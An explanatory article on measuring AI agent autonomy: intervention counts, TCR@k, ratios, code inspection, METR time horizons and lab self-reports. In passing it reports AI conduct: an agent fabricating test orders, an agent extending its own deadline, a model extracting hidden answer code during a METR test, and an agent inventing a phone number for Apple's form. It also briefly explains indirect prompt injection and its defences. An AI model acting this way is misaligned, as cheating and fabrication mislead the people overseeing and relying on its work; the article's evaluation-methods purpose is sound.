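# Measuring autonomy in AI agents when human interventions are not logged

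## What is autonomy in an AI agent, and what does a run leave on record?

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model works on a task by taking an action, reading the result and choosing the next action. A chatbot returns text and waits for the next question. An agent asked to repair a program can open and change its files, run the tests, read the failures and repeat the process until the tests pass or it gives up. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of "agent". Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, surveyed the literature and found that even the leading developers stress different properties. OpenAI's definition emphasizes accomplishing tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic's emphasizes the model's control over its own process and tools. A minimal definition is enough for measurement. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026),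 a study of how people use the company's agents, counts any AI system as an agent if it has tools that let it take actions, such as running code or messaging other agents.

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions. It gives the model tools, memory and permissions, and runs the loop that feeds each result back to the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide to testing, points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. A result measured in one harness may therefore not hold for the same model in another.

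A run is an agent's continuous work on one task, from the first instruction to the end. The session log is the machine record of the run's messages, tool calls, outputs and errors, with their times.

### A short run and its log

In an invented example, a shop's website shows wrong delivery dates, and at 10:00 a developer asks an agent to fix them. The agent searches the code, edits the line that computes the date and runs the tests, two of which fail. When it tries to install a missing software package, the harness asks the developer for permission and she clicks yes. The agent then tries to read the shop's live database, gets an access error, and makes up a few sample orders to test on instead. Meanwhile, the developer spots a wrong time zone in a settings file and corrects it in her own editor. A colleague at the next desk remarks that the table of public holidays looks out of date, so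 she types an instruction to check that too. By 10:40 all the tests pass.

Most of this is in the session log: the request, the files the agent opened and changed, the failed tests, the access error, the sample orders, and the typed line about holidays. Commercial harnesses can produce detailed records. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes structured records of each prompt, each request to the model, each error in those requests, and each tool result. Its documentation for another agent, Cowork, describes records of every decision on whether the agent may use a tool, and whether a user, a setting, or an automatic script made that decision. With such a record, an analyst could tell whether the developer clicked to approve an action or a standing permission allowed it.

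The log shows that someone corrected the time zone only if the agent happened to read the settings file both before and after the change, and even then it doesn't show who made it. Claude Code's undo feature, which restores files from snapshots kept separately from the session log, has a similar gap. Anthropic warns that these snapshots normally do not capture changes a person makes outside the program. The colleague's remark is also missing from the log, which contains only the typed instruction that resulted from it. A later reader would take that instruction for the developer's own idea.

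Some help is physical or mechanical and easy to overlook. *AgentRewind* (2026), which describes a system that lets agents return to an earlier point in their work, reports four manual interventions during its formal test runs. Each time, somebody killed a process that was waiting for keyboard input and could not time out. A session log alone might show only that the command had failed or ended. The researchers could count these interventions because they kept a separate log, during the runs, of when, why and how people stepped in.

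Session logs are also an incomplete record of the agent, because they include a plan only if the agent wrote one down. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares what agents planned, what they did and what they later reported. Of its 5,851 sessions, 5,475 contained at least one tool call, but only 2,646 had both a log of actions and a stated plan that the extraction software could recover. According to the paper, the sessions without a plan are not a random subset, so the 2,646 may not be typical.

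An agent's own account of a run can also be wrong. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five research runs with intervention logs. In three of them, after the harness shortened the conversation to save space, the agent mistook an old message telling it to resume for a new one and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. The researchers took all times from a separate management record instead.

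A company that supplies the model often has less information than any of these researchers. Anthropic cannot reliably group the separate requests from a customer's software into sessions, and it cannot see whether a person reviews the agent's work downstream. An agent can therefore look entirely independent in the provider's data even when someone checks everything it does.

### What it can do, what it may do, what it did

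People use the word "autonomy" for what an agent can do alone, what it has permission to do alone, and what it did alone in a given run. These can easily differ, and much of the confusion in reports on agents comes from treating evidence about one as evidence about another.

Evidence about what an agent can do alone comes from tests in which nobody helps it. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic compared this with ordinary use of Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. The median turn, measured from when the agent starts working to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic reads this as a sign that users give the models less freedom than they could handle. That may well be right, but the comparison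 is loose, as Anthropic acknowledges, because METR's figure is the time a human would need for the task, while Anthropic's is how long the agent's turn lasted.

Permission is easiest to see when an agent has explicit modes. *HERA* (2026) assesses an agent that measures quantum devices in a laboratory and has two modes. In the restricted mode, it writes each block of measurement code and a human operator executes it. In the autonomous mode, it executes the code itself. It may not change a safety limit in either mode. If it detects a possible risk to the equipment, it stops, notifies the operator and returns to the restricted mode until the operator grants autonomy again. The operator did so on one occasion, after judging a leakage acceptable. The agent's permissions therefore changed during the work while its capabilities stayed the same.

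What the agent did alone is a matter of history, and it is the only one of these that an intervention count bears on. Suppose a person stepped in twice during a run. The count does not reveal whether the agent would have failed without the help or would have found the answer ten minutes later. Nor does it reveal what the agent had permission to do, since an agent with every permission can still receive help, and an agent that must ask before deleting files will never ask if the task involves no deletion. (Where one intervention ends and the next begins is a further difficulty, which studies resolve in different ways.)

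For judging a run, autonomy is how far the agent carried out the task without a person deciding, correcting or acting for it. It is a feature of the run under its particular conditions. Anthropic takes much the same view, describing autonomy as "not a fixed property of a model or system" and attributing it to a combination of the model's behaviour, how the user oversees it and the product's design.

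### Levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Its scale has five levels, each named after the role that remains for the user.

| Level | Role of the user | How the work goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and drives the work; the agent helps on demand |
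| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out parts of the task; the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and acts, and consults the user on direction and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only for obstacles it cannot resolve, credentials, or consent to consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | The user can watch and can switch the agent off, but cannot otherwise affect the work |

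Their central claim is that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy and can do so independently of its capability. They describe how an agent would behave at each level with the same model, tools, computer and request, which is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 2, the agent tells the user that an article is behind a paywall, and the user decides to skip it. At level 4, it asks for a password when it finds a login screen and ignores whatever it still can't access. At level 5, it has nobody to ask and changes its plan. The same locked article can therefore lead to a human decision or to none, even though the model is equally capable in each case. A level 4 agent that meets no serious obstacle and needs no approval for its actions can also finish without human involvement, and its log will then look like that of a level 5 agent.

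The claim is convincing about how much an agent is allowed to do alone. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every step, and can let a simple one process calculations in the background all day. The claim is less convincing about how much help an agent needs, which is what Feng and colleagues' proposed test measures. In this "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts the tasks alone. If it misses a set standard of success, the user offers approvals and rejections in the next round, then feedback and direction, and so on until the agent passes. The least involvement it needs to pass determines its level. But a stronger model in the same harness would pass with less help and so earn a higher level, although nobody had changed the design. Feng and colleagues accept that capability may influence autonomy, but it seems they need to concede more, because the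 test result depends on both capability and design. The test also requires the user to record each involvement as it happens, so it cannot assign a level afterwards to a run in which nobody did.

Other scales differ from this one. Among those that Lassiter and Bent compare, one ranks agents by how much of the work they can do unaided, and another ranks them by the role of the AI. As a result, "consultant" refers to the machine on one scale and the human on another.

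### When the number is not the thing

Whichever sense of autonomy an evaluator has in mind, they eventually have to measure it with a number. Construct validity is how well a number measures what it is named after. An arithmetic test made of long written problems has poor construct validity if reading ability determines the scores, regardless of arithmetic ability.

Anthropic calls turn length in Claude Code an imperfect proxy for autonomy. A longer turn means more time without a person, but a faster model finishes the same work in shorter turns without being any less independent, and harder tasks make turns longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, and the company can report only the net result of these influences. Other numerical measures of autonomy, including the intervention count, raise the same question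 of whether a change in the number reflects a change in autonomy.

When human interventions are not logged, the record of a run cannot establish how much the agent did by itself. Suppose an agent worked for two weeks to make a piece of scientific software run faster, and succeeded. Several people checked on it during that time. One restarted a machine and another may have suggested a different algorithm over lunch, but nobody wrote anything down. From the session log, the team can report 140 errors, eleven abandoned approaches and four changes of plan. These are actual events, but they do not establish that the agent overcame 140 obstacles alone, because a person could have helped resolve any of them.

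A project that logged its human interventions shows how much can be hidden when no such log exists. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes an agent that worked on the design of an image-recognition model for about ten weeks, over roughly a hundred experiments. It improved the design quickly, then tried dozens of ideas with little gain, then began to make progress again. The paper's table of human interventions has nine entries, from the opening brief to the decision to stop. According to the table, people gave the agent access to the research literature, pointed out a plateau and told it to favour structural changes over tuning, and later supplied a list of five example directions. The agent's later hypotheses included adaptations of all five. Progress resumed when the agent gained access to the literature, but other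 parts of the workflow changed at the same time, and a single run cannot separate their effects. Without the table, the list of experiments would still show the long plateau, the discarded ideas and the turn to bolder designs, and readers would naturally conclude that the agent had got past the plateau without help.

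## What numbers do evaluators use for autonomy?

Safdar and Saadeldin's table lists nine human interventions in about ten weeks. A count like this is the simplest measure of autonomy, but it is hard to interpret. Nine interventions could be a lot for one task and very few for a hundred experiments, and the count does not show whether the work succeeded. Evaluators have therefore combined intervention counts with success rates, or divided them by the number of decisions or tasks in a run. Other measures need no intervention log because they come from the agent's code or from tests in which nobody helps.

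### Interventions and success together

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, define two measures for a set of tasks. Human-in-the-loop load is the total number of human interventions on the tasks that the agent completes successfully. Task completion rate with at most k interventions, or TCR@k, is the share of all tasks that the agent completes successfully with no more than k interventions on each. If n is the number of tasks and vᵢ is the number of interventions on task i, then:

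load = the sum of vᵢ over the successful tasks

TCR@k = (the number of successful tasks with vᵢ ≤ k) ÷ n

A failed task adds nothing to the load, but it does lower TCR@k.

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks. Two fail, and eight succeed with 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5 interventions. The load is the sum, 12. Three of the ten tasks succeeded without help, so TCR@0 is 30%. Two more succeeded with a single intervention, which brings TCR@1 to 50%, and another succeeded with two, which brings TCR@2 to 60%. With no limit on interventions, TCR is the ordinary success rate, 80%.

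The mean is 1.5 interventions per successful task, but it doesn't show how uneven the help was. Three tasks needed none, while two took eight of the twelve interventions. A second agent could also complete eight tasks out of ten, four with one intervention each and four with two. Its load would also be 12 and its mean 1.5, but it would have completed no task without help.

| Interventions allowed per task | First agent | Second agent |
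|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 40% |
| 2 | 60% | 80% |
| 3 | 70% | 80% |
| No limit | 80% | 80% |

Someone who wants to leave an agent running overnight should choose the first, and someone who can step in twice on every task should choose the second, but the mean does not help them choose.

The load can also fall when an agent accomplishes less. If the first agent had failed the task on which it received five interventions, its load would have dropped from 12 to 7 and its mean from 1.5 to 1. A load is therefore informative only alongside a success rate.

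### Simulated approvals

These measures come from research on computer security. An agent that reads emails or web pages may follow instructions that an attacker has planted there (an attack known as indirect prompt injection). One defence, information-flow control, labels each piece of data to show whether it comes from a trusted source and who may read it. Anything the agent derives from the data inherits the labels. Before each consequential action, the harness checks the labels against a security policy. If the action fails this check, the harness blocks it or asks a person for approval.

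Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier studies overstated how much such defences reduce task completion. Those studies compared the share of tasks that protected agents completed without approvals with the share completed by unprotected agents, which effectively had unlimited approvals. For the first agent in the example above, this would mean comparing 30% with 80% and attributing the difference to the defence.

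The Prudentia researchers compared four agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark with tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work. The basic agent needs approval for every consequential action. The second is the same agent with label checks, and needs approval only when a check fails. FIDES, an existing system, also hides untrusted data from the model that does the planning until that model chooses to look at it. Prudentia gives the model the policies so that it can plan around them, and can also ask the user to endorse data as trustworthy. If an email contains ten chores, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. Whether this is a tenth of the human involvement depends on what counts as one intervention, which is disputed.

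| Agent, using OpenAI's o3-mini model | Load | TCR@0 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic with label checks | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

The loads are not whole numbers because each is a mean over five repetitions, and the figure for Prudentia follows from the reported reduction of 2.9 times against the basic agent. The load fell by a third, from 48.2 to 32.4, because the label checks changed which actions needed approval, so the harness required it less often. Both agents completed the same share of tasks, so the drop does not reflect a difference in ability.

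With a different model, o4-mini, Prudentia's load was 19.2 and FIDES's was 36.8. Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2% against 75.7%, so some of its advantage may come from leaving out tasks it failed. This effect is probably small, since the gap in load is much larger than the gap in completion.

The researchers also used WASP, a benchmark on simulated copies of the websites GitLab and Reddit. Prudentia needed no approvals there, while the basic agent averaged between 1.00 and 3.65, depending on the model and the site. But the user's tasks in WASP are to post a comment or upvote a post, and an agent can do either without reading any untrusted text. A load of zero is therefore a much weaker result than it would be on tasks that depend on the contents of a stranger's email. The WASP loads are also averages, while the AgentDojo loads are totals, so 3.65 and 48.2 are not comparable.

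Kolluri and colleagues ran the agents without human participants, whereas Anthropic's study of Claude Code drew on real use. They counted the actions that would have needed approval under each agent's rules, assumed that a human would have approved them, and used the count as the load. For the agents with label checks, these were the actions that failed a policy check. A real user might refuse, take an hour to reply, or click yes without reading, a habit that the paper discusses as "confirmation fatigue". A user might also correct an agent that had misunderstood the task. The load would not include that correction, because the policy checks are there to stop attacks, and an agent can make an ordinary mistake without breaking any policy.

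The assumption that the user always approves also explains why the load leaves out unsuccessful runs. In most of them, the agent kept attempting actions that failed the policy check, and the experiment let it continue despite making no progress. A person would soon have noticed and stopped it, so including these runs would have added many approvals that nobody would have given.

That is sensible for a simulation but would be a mistake in a study with real users, because a person who approves nine actions before giving up on a task has still spent the time. In the worked example, the load would remain 12 however much help people gave on the two failed tasks.

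### Ratios and their denominators

People have more chances to step in during a three-week run than during a ten-minute one. Ratios are meant to correct for this, but each depends on how an analyst counts the units in its denominator.

*Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of chemistry agents, suggests dividing the number of mandatory human gates by the number of consequential decisions. A gate is mandatory if the ordinary work cannot continue without it. Monitoring, later inspection, emergency stops and setting the initial constraints do not count. The survey gives the example of AutoLabs, which writes and corrects laboratory protocols. A person must verify each protocol before the instruments run, so this check counts as a mandatory gate.

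In the earlier example of the shop's website, the developer stepped in three times, but only her click to approve the installation was a mandatory gate. The agent could have continued without her correction or her typed instruction, so the numerator is one. The ratio measures how often the workflow requires a person and excludes help that people volunteer.

The denominator, the number of consequential decisions, is harder to count. Li and colleagues mention decisions such as the choice of a candidate molecule, a hypothesis, a plan, a tool, or a rule for when to stop. Session logs do not normally mark these, so the analyst has to divide the run into decisions. If a run has four gates and the analyst finds 20 decisions, the ratio is 0.20. An analyst who treats every choice of tool as a separate decision might find 80, which lowers the ratio for the same run to 0.05. An agent that keeps changing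 its plan for no good reason also makes more decisions, and so appears to need people less.

The survey offers this ratio as a supplement to a four-level scale. An agent reaches a level only if it can complete the relevant cycle of action and feedback with no mandatory gates. AutoLabs is at level 2 instead of level 3 because of its one verification step, and it would still be at level 2 if it had ten. Li and colleagues also propose reporting the share of runs in which the agent completes the cycle without a gate, which is close to TCR@0.

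Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, a framework for supply chains, divide by tasks. Here a task is a single item of work within a run, and the agent may create such tasks itself when it breaks down a larger goal. The initiative rate is the number of tasks the agent created divided by all tasks. The consultation rate is the number of tasks on which it consulted somebody, again divided by all tasks. A composite autonomy score combines them:

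autonomy score = w₁ × initiative rate + w₂ × (1 − consultation rate)

The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1, and the organisation using the score chooses them.

Suppose an agent receives three tasks, creates nine more, and consults the user on six of the twelve. Its initiative rate is 0.75 and its consultation rate is 0.50. The autonomy score is about 0.63 with equal weights, 0.70 with a weight of 0.8 on initiative, and 0.55 with a weight of 0.8 on consultation. Because the score depends on the weights, it can't be interpreted without them.

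Now suppose that the agent breaks the same work into smaller pieces, creating 21 tasks instead of nine, and asks the same six questions about six of them. Its initiative rate rises to 0.88, its consultation rate falls to 0.25 and, with equal weights, its score rises to 0.81, even though the user has answered as many questions as before. The consultation rate also counts tasks rather than questions, so ten questions about one task have the same effect as a single question.

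The framework's developers tested the score on a simulated supply chain of a factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer, each managed by an agent. Their instructions set five levels of autonomy, from an agent that leaves every decision to the user to one that the user can only observe. In 240 simulations, the scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.97 and averaged 0.83. They clustered near the top even though the runs were divided evenly among the five levels. One possible reason is that an agent that creates many small tasks raises its initiative rate and lowers its consultation rate.

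Higher scores went with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer, with no clear relationship for the factory or the wholesaler. Trumpler and colleagues conclude that autonomy is separate from capability and not always desirable. The results are consistent with this, but the "user" was a software function that approved every request, so the experiment cannot show whether consulting a knowledgeable person would have improved the agents' decisions.

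### Reading the code

Some autonomy measures depend on a record of interventions even though they appear not to. *Intelligence Impact Quotient (IIQ)* (Rajah, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for how deeply an organisation uses AI, with autonomy as one factor. This factor increases logarithmically with the hours an agent is actively running and the number of turns it takes without user intervention, so a 20-hour run counts for more than a two-hour run but not ten times as much. An analyst could easily read the hours and the total number of turns from a session log, but would have to know when somebody intervened in order to exclude the turns that don't count.

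Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, avoid the problem by not looking at runs at all. They inspect the orchestration code, the part of the harness that connects the model to its tools, to other agents and to the user. Their study covers ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. It scores each as lower, middle or higher in autonomy on five attributes:

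- the actions the system can take, from conversation only to running any code
- the environment it runs in, from tightly restricted to open access to the internet and the local machine
- the orchestration of its agents, from a fixed sequence to interaction without a set end
- the human in the loop, from always consulting the user to never doing so
- observability, from dashboards that a user can understand to no logs

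Evaluators can sometimes score the human-in-the-loop attribute from a single setting. In AutoGen, for example, a developer can set an agent to seek human input always, never, or only about when to stop. Seven of the ten applications received the higher score on this attribute, which means their agents never consult the user.

Three researchers scored the applications with substantial agreement overall, reaching a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa was 0.65 for the human in the loop but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add their own tools, which are not part of AutoGen. Cihon and colleagues also raise a question that they cannot answer with their three grades. An agent that needs approval only after trying several ways of finding information is more autonomous than one that needs approval after each mouse click,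 but it is not obvious by how much.

Code inspection is safe and uses few resources because nobody has to run the agent. Evaluators can also do it long after a run has ended, if the code and its settings survive. It establishes only the agent's permissions. Even an agent set to "always" can continue without an answer after a delay if the developer has given it an automatic reply. A system that consults the user through one agent may also have many others that never do. For the shop's website, the code would show that the harness asks before installing a package, but not what the developer answered.

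### Time horizon

The best-known number is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An agent's time horizon is the time a human typically takes to do tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them, though for some tasks it has to estimate the time. It then runs the agent on each task several times and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. In the original paper, this was about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 model.

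METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of current measurements, explains that the hours in a five-hour time horizon describe how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

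Nobody helps the agent during these tests, so the time horizon is similar to TCR@0 and gives no information about how much help people give the agent in use. One of the measure's main authors makes this point in a note on its limitations (METR, 2026). Most projects that take people months involve collaboration, whereas METR's tasks are self-contained. An agent with a three-year time horizon might be able to do a three-year job independently, or only with the feedback that an employee normally gets from a manager. The tests cannot distinguish between these possibilities because none of the tasks involves a continuing exchange with a human.

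The note also warns that human work may not shrink in proportion to the number of interventions. An agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, and each failure will take more work to fix. For example, ten three-minute interventions take half an hour, while five twelve-minute interventions take an hour. To find out how much time an agent saves, researchers would need to use sources such as screen recordings to measure how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and correcting.

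Time-horizon estimates are imprecise. METR's figure of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 has a 95% confidence interval from one hour and 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The estimates also depend on what counts as success. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) found a higher rate of detected cheating than for any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such cases. An agent that copies the answer has had no human help, but it has not carried out the task, so a measure of autonomy should not count the task as completed.

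METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), concludes that these capabilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. METR's previous set of tasks had become unreliable for time horizons above 16 hours, and the update adds much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report by The Information, says that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

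The update also includes more open-ended tasks, with much weaker results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In long research runs, people may help most by advising on which direction to take, as they did in Safdar and Saadeldin's project. A time horizon of a working week on tasks with checkable answers is therefore weak evidence that an agent could do without such advice.

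### What the laboratories report about themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on their own research, which is closer to ordinary work than a benchmark is. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that works under human direction, with people still setting the priorities, on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention.

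If more than half of the successes needed help, then TCR@0 for those tasks was less than half of TCR without a limit. In the worked example, five of the eight successful tasks (63%) involved help, so a similar agent would fit OpenAI's description. So would an agent that received 20 interventions on each of those five tasks. The share also leaves out any time people spent on tasks that failed.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's internal data to argue that benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do in real research. He finds that the length of task at which OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. This is a useful check on the benchmarks, but the tasks differ, and success may not mean the same thing, because METR's agents have to succeed alone while many of the successes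 OpenAI reports involved a person.

Anthropic's index is the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "leads". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put this share at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. The category includes work under human supervision, so the index cannot be used to estimate how much research happens without human intervention. It is also not comparable with OpenAI's figure, which is a share of successful tasks of a certain length rather than of all research work.

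Both companies measured their own internal work using their own definitions, and Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings. METR has studied Anthropic from outside, but on a different question. According to Newsroom America, METR's heavily redacted report found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at the company. Such a speed-up could come from agents that work alone or that people correct every few minutes, so it does not show how autonomous the agents were.

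## What counts as one human intervention?

The load, TCR@k and the ratios all require a definition of one intervention. Evaluators define it differently, and their choice can make the count for the same run several times higher. Four projects from 2026 listed their interventions in enough detail to show how.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) counted five interventions in CRUX #1, an experiment in which an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it on Apple's App Store. *MatHarness* (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted 16 during several weeks of computer simulations of copper-zinc alloys. The six main sessions of *HERA*, the study of an agent that measures quantum devices, had eight in total, and Safdar and Saadeldin's ten-week project at University College Dublin had nine. These counts can't be used to rank the agents,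 because no two of them follow the same rule.

### Whose failure was it?

The agent in CRUX #1 was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in a harness called OpenClaw. In about 45 minutes, it wrote a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, completed Apple's forms and submitted the app for review. Apple approved it ten days later.

Kapoor and colleagues attribute four of the five interventions to Apple's policies or to infrastructure. Apple's software blocks simulated clicks on sensitive dialogs, such as those for two-factor authentication, so a person had to respond to them. A person also had to approve the app's public release and restart a crashed OpenClaw background process. They attribute only the fifth intervention to the agent. While waiting for Apple, the agent could not find the developer account login details that the researchers had given it earlier, so it asked for help. A team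 member suggested using those details again. The agent then searched its memory, found a stored key and carried on without logging in. The headline result therefore counts only this intervention, as "a single avoidable manual intervention".

The researchers describe their treatment of the crash as a judgement call, and there is a good case for deciding the other way. OpenClaw was part of what they were testing. If an agent is a model and its harness together, a crash in the harness is a failure of the agent, and the headline count is two. They attribute the lost login details to a problem with memory management, not a gap in ability, but a harness normally supplies the memory too, so it is hard to see why the lost details should count against the agent and the crash should not. Someone interested only in the model could reasonably leave out both.

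Leaving out Apple's requirements is easier to justify if the question is what the agent can do, because no improvement to the agent would have removed them. But Kapoor and colleagues also warn that people may soon use agents to flood app stores with submissions. Anyone estimating how many apps one person could publish this way would have to count the release approvals, since every app needs one.

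The researchers also told the agent that they would judge it on avoidable human inputs, and that it could freely hand over obstacles that required a human, such as CAPTCHAs, the tests websites use to keep out machines. They thought that without this explanation it might not ask for help even when it should, but they suspect the same framing encouraged it to invent a phone number for Apple's form.

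### Counting messages

The rule in *HERA* leaves much less room for judgement. Once the operator has granted the agent autonomy, every message the operator sends counts as an intervention, however minor. The only exception is a message the operator resends, with no new content, because an outage at the model's provider interrupted the agent.

In each of the six main sessions, the agent had to work out how the graphene sheets were stacked in one of two devices, one with three layers and the other with four. In four sessions, the agent had the laboratory's full knowledge base, including its measurement recipes. In the other two, it had only the software tools. An expert had already measured both devices and sealed his conclusions.

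The researchers list interventions made before the agent stated its conclusion separately from those made after, so readers can recount them either up to the conclusion or through the end of each session.

| Session | Until the conclusion | Whole session |
|---|---|---|
| Three layers, Fable 5 model, full knowledge base | 1 | 2 |
| Four layers, Fable 5, full knowledge base | 0 | 0 |
| Four layers, Fable 5, full knowledge base, repeated | 0 | 0 |
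| Four layers, Opus 5 model, full knowledge base | 0 | 2 |
| Four layers, Fable 5, tools only | 0 | 1 |
| Four layers, Opus 5, tools only | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 2 | 8 |

The count quadruples. It would reach 14 without the exception for repeated messages, because the operator sent the same message six more times during an outage in one of the tools-only sessions.

The effect on a success rate is just as large. Suppose success means naming the same stacking order as the expert, which the agent did in every session but the last. It succeeded without help in four of the six sessions under the first rule, for a TCR@0 of 67%, but in only two under the second, for a TCR@0 of 33%.

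The appropriate counting rule depends on the result being reported. In the Opus 5 session with the full knowledge base, the agent first named the right stacking order with less confidence than the expert. The operator then asked for a finer measurement, and the agent's confidence rose to the expert's level. A report can correctly list no interventions for the first conclusion, but it has to include the operator's request for the second. In the three-layer session, the operator also asked for a finer measurement, but the conclusion did not change. Some of the other late messages had nothing to do with the science, such as one that asked the agent to close the session. A count of messages gives that one the same weight as a request that changed a result.

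A count of messages also doesn't measure how long the agent waited for them. *HERA* therefore separates active time from standby. Standby is any period when the agent is idle because it is waiting for the operator or for the provider to recover from an outage. Active time is the rest of the time between the grant of autonomy and the conclusion. In the three-layer session, the agent was active for 16.2 hours and on standby for 16.6, including 11.4 hours overnight waiting for the operator to rule on the leakage that had made it stop.

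Active time is useful for comparing how quickly agents work, but it doesn't show how long the work depended on a person. It also includes the hours when the instruments are taking a measurement and the agent may have little to decide.

### Help that people give only once

Fei and colleagues built a system of several agents, including one that plans and runs simulations and another that audits the work. The agents studied a catalyst used to make methanol, focusing on how molecules on its surface affect whether zinc atoms stay there or move inwards. People could intervene only by adding a message to the project's record, or by approving or rejecting a proposal there, so the record should be unusually complete.

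| Type of intervention | Number | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Initial specification | 1 | Set the research question |
| Local correction | 3 | Matched simulations to suitable hardware; limited which processes the agent could kill; repaired a fault in restarting calculations |
| Method constraint | 1 | Set a threshold for discarding results |
| Goal steering | 2 | Broadened the thesis; split the work into two papers |
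| Approval or escalation | 9 | Approved the plan, allocated computing time, extended the study and accepted the final claims, among other decisions |

The total is 16. Fei and colleagues argue that it exaggerates the continuing need for people, and divide it into two parts:

H = H_cap + H_run

H_cap counts capability building, the technical corrections that people make once and the system stores as reusable skills. H_run counts per-run oversight, which people would have to provide again in every new project. The paper gives no values for H_cap or H_run, but both can be calculated from its categories. The local corrections and the method constraint became skills, so H_cap is 3 + 1 = 4. The specification, steering and approvals make H_run 1 + 2 + 9 = 12.

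Fei and colleagues consider H_run the true measure of continuous autonomy because H_cap shrinks towards zero when averaged over many projects. If each project needed 12 interventions and the four corrections never recurred, the average over N projects would be 12 + 4/N, which is 16 for one project, 14 for two and 12.4 for ten.

As a forecast, this is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers ran one project. The corrections did not have to be repeated within it, which is encouraging, but a different material could easily bring different faults and require new corrections. A separate series of six sessions in *HERA*, in which the agent looked for superconductivity, gives some idea of what can happen. The researchers corrected the agent's recipe after the first session and again after the second. The sessions had 10, 1, 0, 3, 3 and 0 interventions. The early corrections may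 well have helped, but people still had to step in later. (It is not a clean test, because the last two sessions also gave the agent more autonomy.)

Excluding the method constraint is particularly questionable. A person told the system to discard any result in which the molecules shifted the energy by more than 0.5 electronvolts, because a shift that large suggested the simulated surface had rearranged itself. This removed eight of the 25 data points. The main finding, that most of the molecules drive zinc away from the surface, rests on 14 of the remaining 17. Deciding which data to discard is part of the science. If the next project uses the same threshold, nobody will have to intervene, but a person will still have made that decision.

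The boundary between H_cap and H_run is also inconsistent. One of the nine approvals adopted a uniform sampling density for the simulations, which became a permanent check, much as the threshold did. Yet Fei and colleagues count the threshold in H_cap and the sampling density in H_run. The split would be 5 and 11 if both were counted in H_cap, or 3 and 13 if both were counted in H_run.

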